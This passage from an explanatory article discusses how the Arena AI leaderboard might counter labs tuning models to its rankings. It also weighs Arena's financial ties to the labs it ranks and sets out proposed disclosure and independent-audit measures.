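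Arena could not easily copy this remedy. It would need the weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude, or their makers' permission to train them. Visitors would then vote on specially trained versions instead of the models they can use, which is what people objected to with Llama 4. If every model received a lot of the same training, the ranking would also partly measure how well each one learns from extra material. Chen and colleagues call their method imperfect for this reason. Their theory also leaves out the noise in scores, which is substantial on Arena.

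A publisher could instead change how it counts wins. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Donahue and Raghavan, which found theoretically that an ordinary win rate can lead competitors to make similar products, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialize. Weighting wins this way would help users who need a specialist model, but someone would have to choose the weights.

### Whether the ranker is independent

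All these remedies depend on the organization that runs the ranking. Arena earns $100 million a year by selling evaluations to customers that include the labs it ranks. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among its backers.

Sacra reports that labs can pay Arena to test unreleased models on the same platform, and with the same visitors, that produce its public scores. According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive acknowledged that its revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. A dissatisfied lab could therefore cut its spending quickly. A strict limit on private variants would be costly for Arena if its best customers wanted to test many of them.

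None of this shows that Arena has favoured a customer. Its founders say the method is neutral, and part of that defence is strong. Visitors vote without knowing which lab made an answer, so Arena can't sell their preferences. It also has a commercial reason to be fair, because labs would have little use for scores that nobody believed. But blind voting doesn't prevent bias in the decisions Arena makes itself, such as how many variants a lab may test, how often each model appears and when to retire one. The audit's main complaints were about these decisions, and it covered a period before the paid service existed.

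Arena has published its scoring software and a fraction of its data, and says that anyone can therefore audit the ranking. Outsiders can check the arithmetic with these. But the audit found that the published data left out contests with private variants, so outsiders can't check whether Arena treated all labs alike before their models went public.

As a safeguard, *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed that Arena publish every three months which models it had tested and retired, and how often each had met the others. The delay would protect labs' release plans. Arena could also state beside each score whether the model's maker is a customer or an investor, and let an outside auditor see the complete records and the list of sales. The auditor could then check whether a lab's models appeared in more contests, or the lab was allowed more variants, after it began paying. New models get extra contests,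 so the auditor should compare the paying lab's models with models of the same age from labs that didn't buy anything.
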